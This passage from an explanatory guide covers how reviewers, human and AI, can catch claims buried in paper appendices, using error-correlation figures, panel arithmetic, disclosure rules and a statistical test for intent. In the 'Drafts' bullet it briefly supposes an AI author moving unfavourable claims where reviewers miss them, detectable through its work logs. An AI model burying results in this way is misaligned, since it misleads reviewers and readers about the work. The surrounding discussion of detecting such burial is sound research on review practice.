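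One reviewer should see the whole table, since Fukui found that agents miss most contradictions between distant sections when a document is divided among them. If a document is too long for one agent, several could fill in the table and a final agent could compare the entries, although Fukui did not test this. For contracts, *ContraVis* (2026) links related clauses so that a reviewer can see them together. Three contract experts assessed its usefulness, but the evaluation didn't measure how many contradictions it helps people find.

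The reviewer also needs to be told to compare. In *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026), two AI judges read reviews of papers whose figures conflicted with the text. Without special instructions, 22.6% of the reviews asserted a contradiction. The rate was 53.8% when the instructions asked for a consistency check and 44.1% when they named the relevant figure. Placing the image beside the conflicting text did not help. The judges didn't have the answers, so some of these assertions may have been wrong. The benchmark's own scoring gave lower rates throughout, and by that measure asking for a consistency check raised the rate from 4.3% to only 17.2%.

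### Combining reviewers with different blind spots

Suppose a human referee misses 90% of the flaws in appendices and an AI reviewer misses 50%. If their misses are independent, both miss a flaw with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If they tend to miss the same flaws, the probability is higher:

P(both miss) = 0.45 + 0.15 × r

Here r is the correlation between the referee's misses and the AI reviewer's, where 0 means that the misses coincide no more often than by chance. The result can't exceed 0.5, because the AI reviewer finds half of the flaws whatever the referee does.

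The referee therefore adds little in the appendix but may add more elsewhere. Suppose half of a paper's flaws are in the appendix and half are in its framing, and that the referee misses 40% of the framing flaws while the AI reviewer misses 80%. Each alone misses 65% of all flaws. Together they miss about 39%, made up of 45% of those in the appendix and 32% of those in the framing. Two AI reviewers, each with the AI reviewer's miss rates and with a correlation of 0.56, would together miss about 56% of all flaws.

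Recent AI models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated what such errors do to a panel of AI judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, the panel provides about as much information as this number of independent judges:

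n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Those three and three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Those six and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

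When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. An editor should therefore be cautious when several AI reviewers all find nothing wrong with an appendix.

Adding weaker models made the panel in the last row more varied but not more accurate. Its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three models in the second row. The choice of models also matters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong. Across four pairs, the rate ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%.

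Voting is a poor way to combine the findings of reviewers looking for a hidden flaw, because it would discard an objection that only one reviewer raised, and a buried claim is likely to produce that kind of objection. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. It is better to collect all the objections and check each against the document.

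These studies asked models to answer questions or judge answers, which may produce more shared errors than searching a paper does. Evidence from reviewing is more encouraging. Zubeldia and colleagues compared which planted errors different reviewing systems detected in astrophysics papers and found correlations of 0.2 to 0.54. The correlation between Skepthical and Claude Code with the long prompt was 0.27 overall and only about 0.04 for citations and for numbers.

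Skepthical missed 29.4% of the errors and Claude Code missed 39.0%. Given the correlation of 0.27 between their misses, neither tool would find about 17% of the errors. Running both would therefore find about 83%, compared with 70.6% for Skepthical alone. It would cost $4.14 per paper, with $2.41 for Skepthical and $1.73 for Claude Code.

There is also some evidence that people and AI complement each other. FactReview found 77.2% of the confirmed problems that human reviewers had reported, so it missed nearly a quarter of them. Reviewers should write down their own objections before reading the AI review, so that they still catch problems it misses.

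### Changing the document's rules

All of these methods take extra effort because authors choose where to put information. A journal could instead require authors to state, beside each headline result, any exclusion or failed check that would change it. The tutoring researchers would then have to mention the exclusion rule next to the 12% figure.

Such a rule would also make burying easier to punish. Leaving the qualification out of the main text would break the rule whatever the authors' motive, so the editor could act without accusing anyone of deception.

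Authors would also have to show where the evidence for each claim is. Greenbaum and colleagues propose that every section of a supplement should link to a corresponding section of the main text, which would make a passage with no counterpart easier to notice. *Paper Pilot* (2026), a system that helps researchers write papers, requires authors to link each claim to a source, data or a calculation before it can pass an approval step. But a link shows only that some evidence exists. The tutoring researchers could link the 12% figure to a correct calculation that leaves out the struggling pupils.

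A rule that is too strict could make papers worse. Greenbaum and colleagues warn that researchers who fear burying important data in a supplement already put so much in the main text that it becomes hard to understand. A rule limited to facts that would change a headline result should add only a few sentences to each paper.

Review software can show which parts have received attention. For code, Rahman and colleagues suggest marking each file as opened or reviewed and warning the team when all the comments fall on a few files. Editors could ask referees to mark each section of a paper as read closely, skimmed or skipped, and then give the skipped sections to somebody else. But referees might tick "read closely" for everything, which would give the editor too much confidence in the review.

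Varying the order of a document makes it harder for authors to predict which parts reviewers will neglect. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, reviewers found 57% of bugs in the first file and 40% in the last. At those rates, a bug that an author puts in the last file has a 40% chance of being found, but if the software puts that file first or last at random, the chance rises to about 48%. Reviewers don't find more bugs overall, because moving one file up moves another down, but authors can no longer choose to put their weakest code where reviewers find the fewest bugs. A paper's argument needs a fixed order, but an editor can ask each referee to begin the appendix at a different section.

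### Testing for intent

Suppose a reviewer lists 40 claims in a paper, 24 in the main text and 16 in the appendix, and judges 12 of them weak, including 10 in the appendix. If every claim were equally likely to be weak, the appendix would contain 12 × 16/40 = 4.8 of the weak claims on average.

To find the probability of ten or more, count the ways to choose 12 claims out of 40 so that at least ten come from the appendix, and divide by all the ways to choose 12:

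| Weak claims in the appendix | Weak claims in the main text | Number of ways |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2,210,208 |
| 11 | 1 | 104,832 |
| 12 | 0 | 1,820 |
| Total | | 2,316,860 |

There are 5,586,853,480 ways to choose 12 claims out of 40, so the probability is about 0.0004, or one in 2,400.

This makes chance an implausible explanation, but it doesn't show that the author was hiding anything. Honest authors also put their main results in the main text and test them thoroughly, and put minor results in the appendix with less testing. Ghosh and colleagues describe appendices as usually longer and less polished than the main text, and full of extra tables and unusual cases, which makes it easy to find flaws in them.

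Ordinary habits could easily concentrate weak claims in the appendix. Suppose an honest author's appendix claims are minor and less tested, so half of them are weak, compared with 10% of the claims in the main text. Among such papers with 12 weak claims, about 39% would have 10 or more of them in the appendix.

Suppose five in every 100 authors bury claims, and 80% of those authors' papers show the pattern. A journal that accused every author whose paper showed the pattern would accuse about 41 in every 100 authors, and 37 of those accused would be honest.

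A fairer test would compare claims of similar importance. The reviewer could ask other people to rate each claim's importance, its strength and whether it helps the author's case, without telling them where it appeared, because they may judge a claim more harshly if they know it came from an appendix. If weak claims were concentrated in the appendix even among the important ones, honest sorting would be a less convincing explanation. It would be less convincing still if equally minor results that helped the author's case had stayed in the main text.

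Other evidence can add weight:

- **Incentive.** The author had something to gain from the reviewer missing the claim, such as a publication or a bonus, and knew which parts reviewers tend to skip.
- **Repetition.** The same author puts unfavourable facts in neglected places across several documents. Repetition of weak appendices alone proves little, because honest habits also repeat.
- **Drafts.** An earlier version had the claim in the main text, and the author moved it after a colleague warned that reviewers would object. For an AI author, logs of its work may show a similar change.
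- **A contrary summary.** The abstract says that the result holds for all pupils, while the appendix says that it holds only for those who attended regularly. Carelessness could still explain one such conflict.

Drafts are probably the most persuasive evidence of intent because they can show that an author chose where to put a claim, and why. Reviewers rarely see them, so investigating intent usually has to wait until an editor, employer or court can demand the records.

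### False accusations and trivial findings

A reviewer can act on a buried claim without deciding why it is there. For the tutoring paper, the reviewer could write that reversing the exclusion rule on page 27 removes the 12% difference, and ask the authors to report both results in the abstract. This protects readers equally well whether the authors were dishonest or disorganised. An accusation could damage an honest researcher's career and might lead other authors to leave out awkward details.

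Reviewers also make false statements about papers, such as saying that a check is missing when it is in the appendix. *Peerify* (2026) presents a system that compares each checkable statement in a review with the whole manuscript, including the appendices. It also presents a set of 800 such statements for testing the system. An editor could require this kind of comparison before sending the authors any serious criticism.

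Making an AI reviewer quicker to object can increase both detections and false alarms. In astrophysics, Claude Opus 4.7's detection rate rose from 36.7% with the short prompt to 52.5% with the concise version of Zubeldia and colleagues' long prompt, but the share of false objections rose from 1.0% to 19.3%. The full long prompt achieved about the same detection rate with only 5.2% false objections, so more detailed instructions can prevent many of the false alarms.

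True but trivial objections are another burden. Ghosh and colleagues argue that a long list of small problems from an appendix can make a paper with a strong idea look unpolished and draw attention away from its contribution. They report that their own recent submissions received such reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a more favourable response to a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where AI reviews cost less than $1 per paper. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and referees preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy.

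An editor can reduce the burden by asking which main claim would change if each objection were right, and by how much. A misspelt variable name would go at the bottom of the list, and the exclusion rule at the top because it removes the paper's main result. FactReview's reports list claims with clear errors first and doubtful ones next, and phrase the doubts as questions for the authors. They don't recommend accepting or rejecting the paper.
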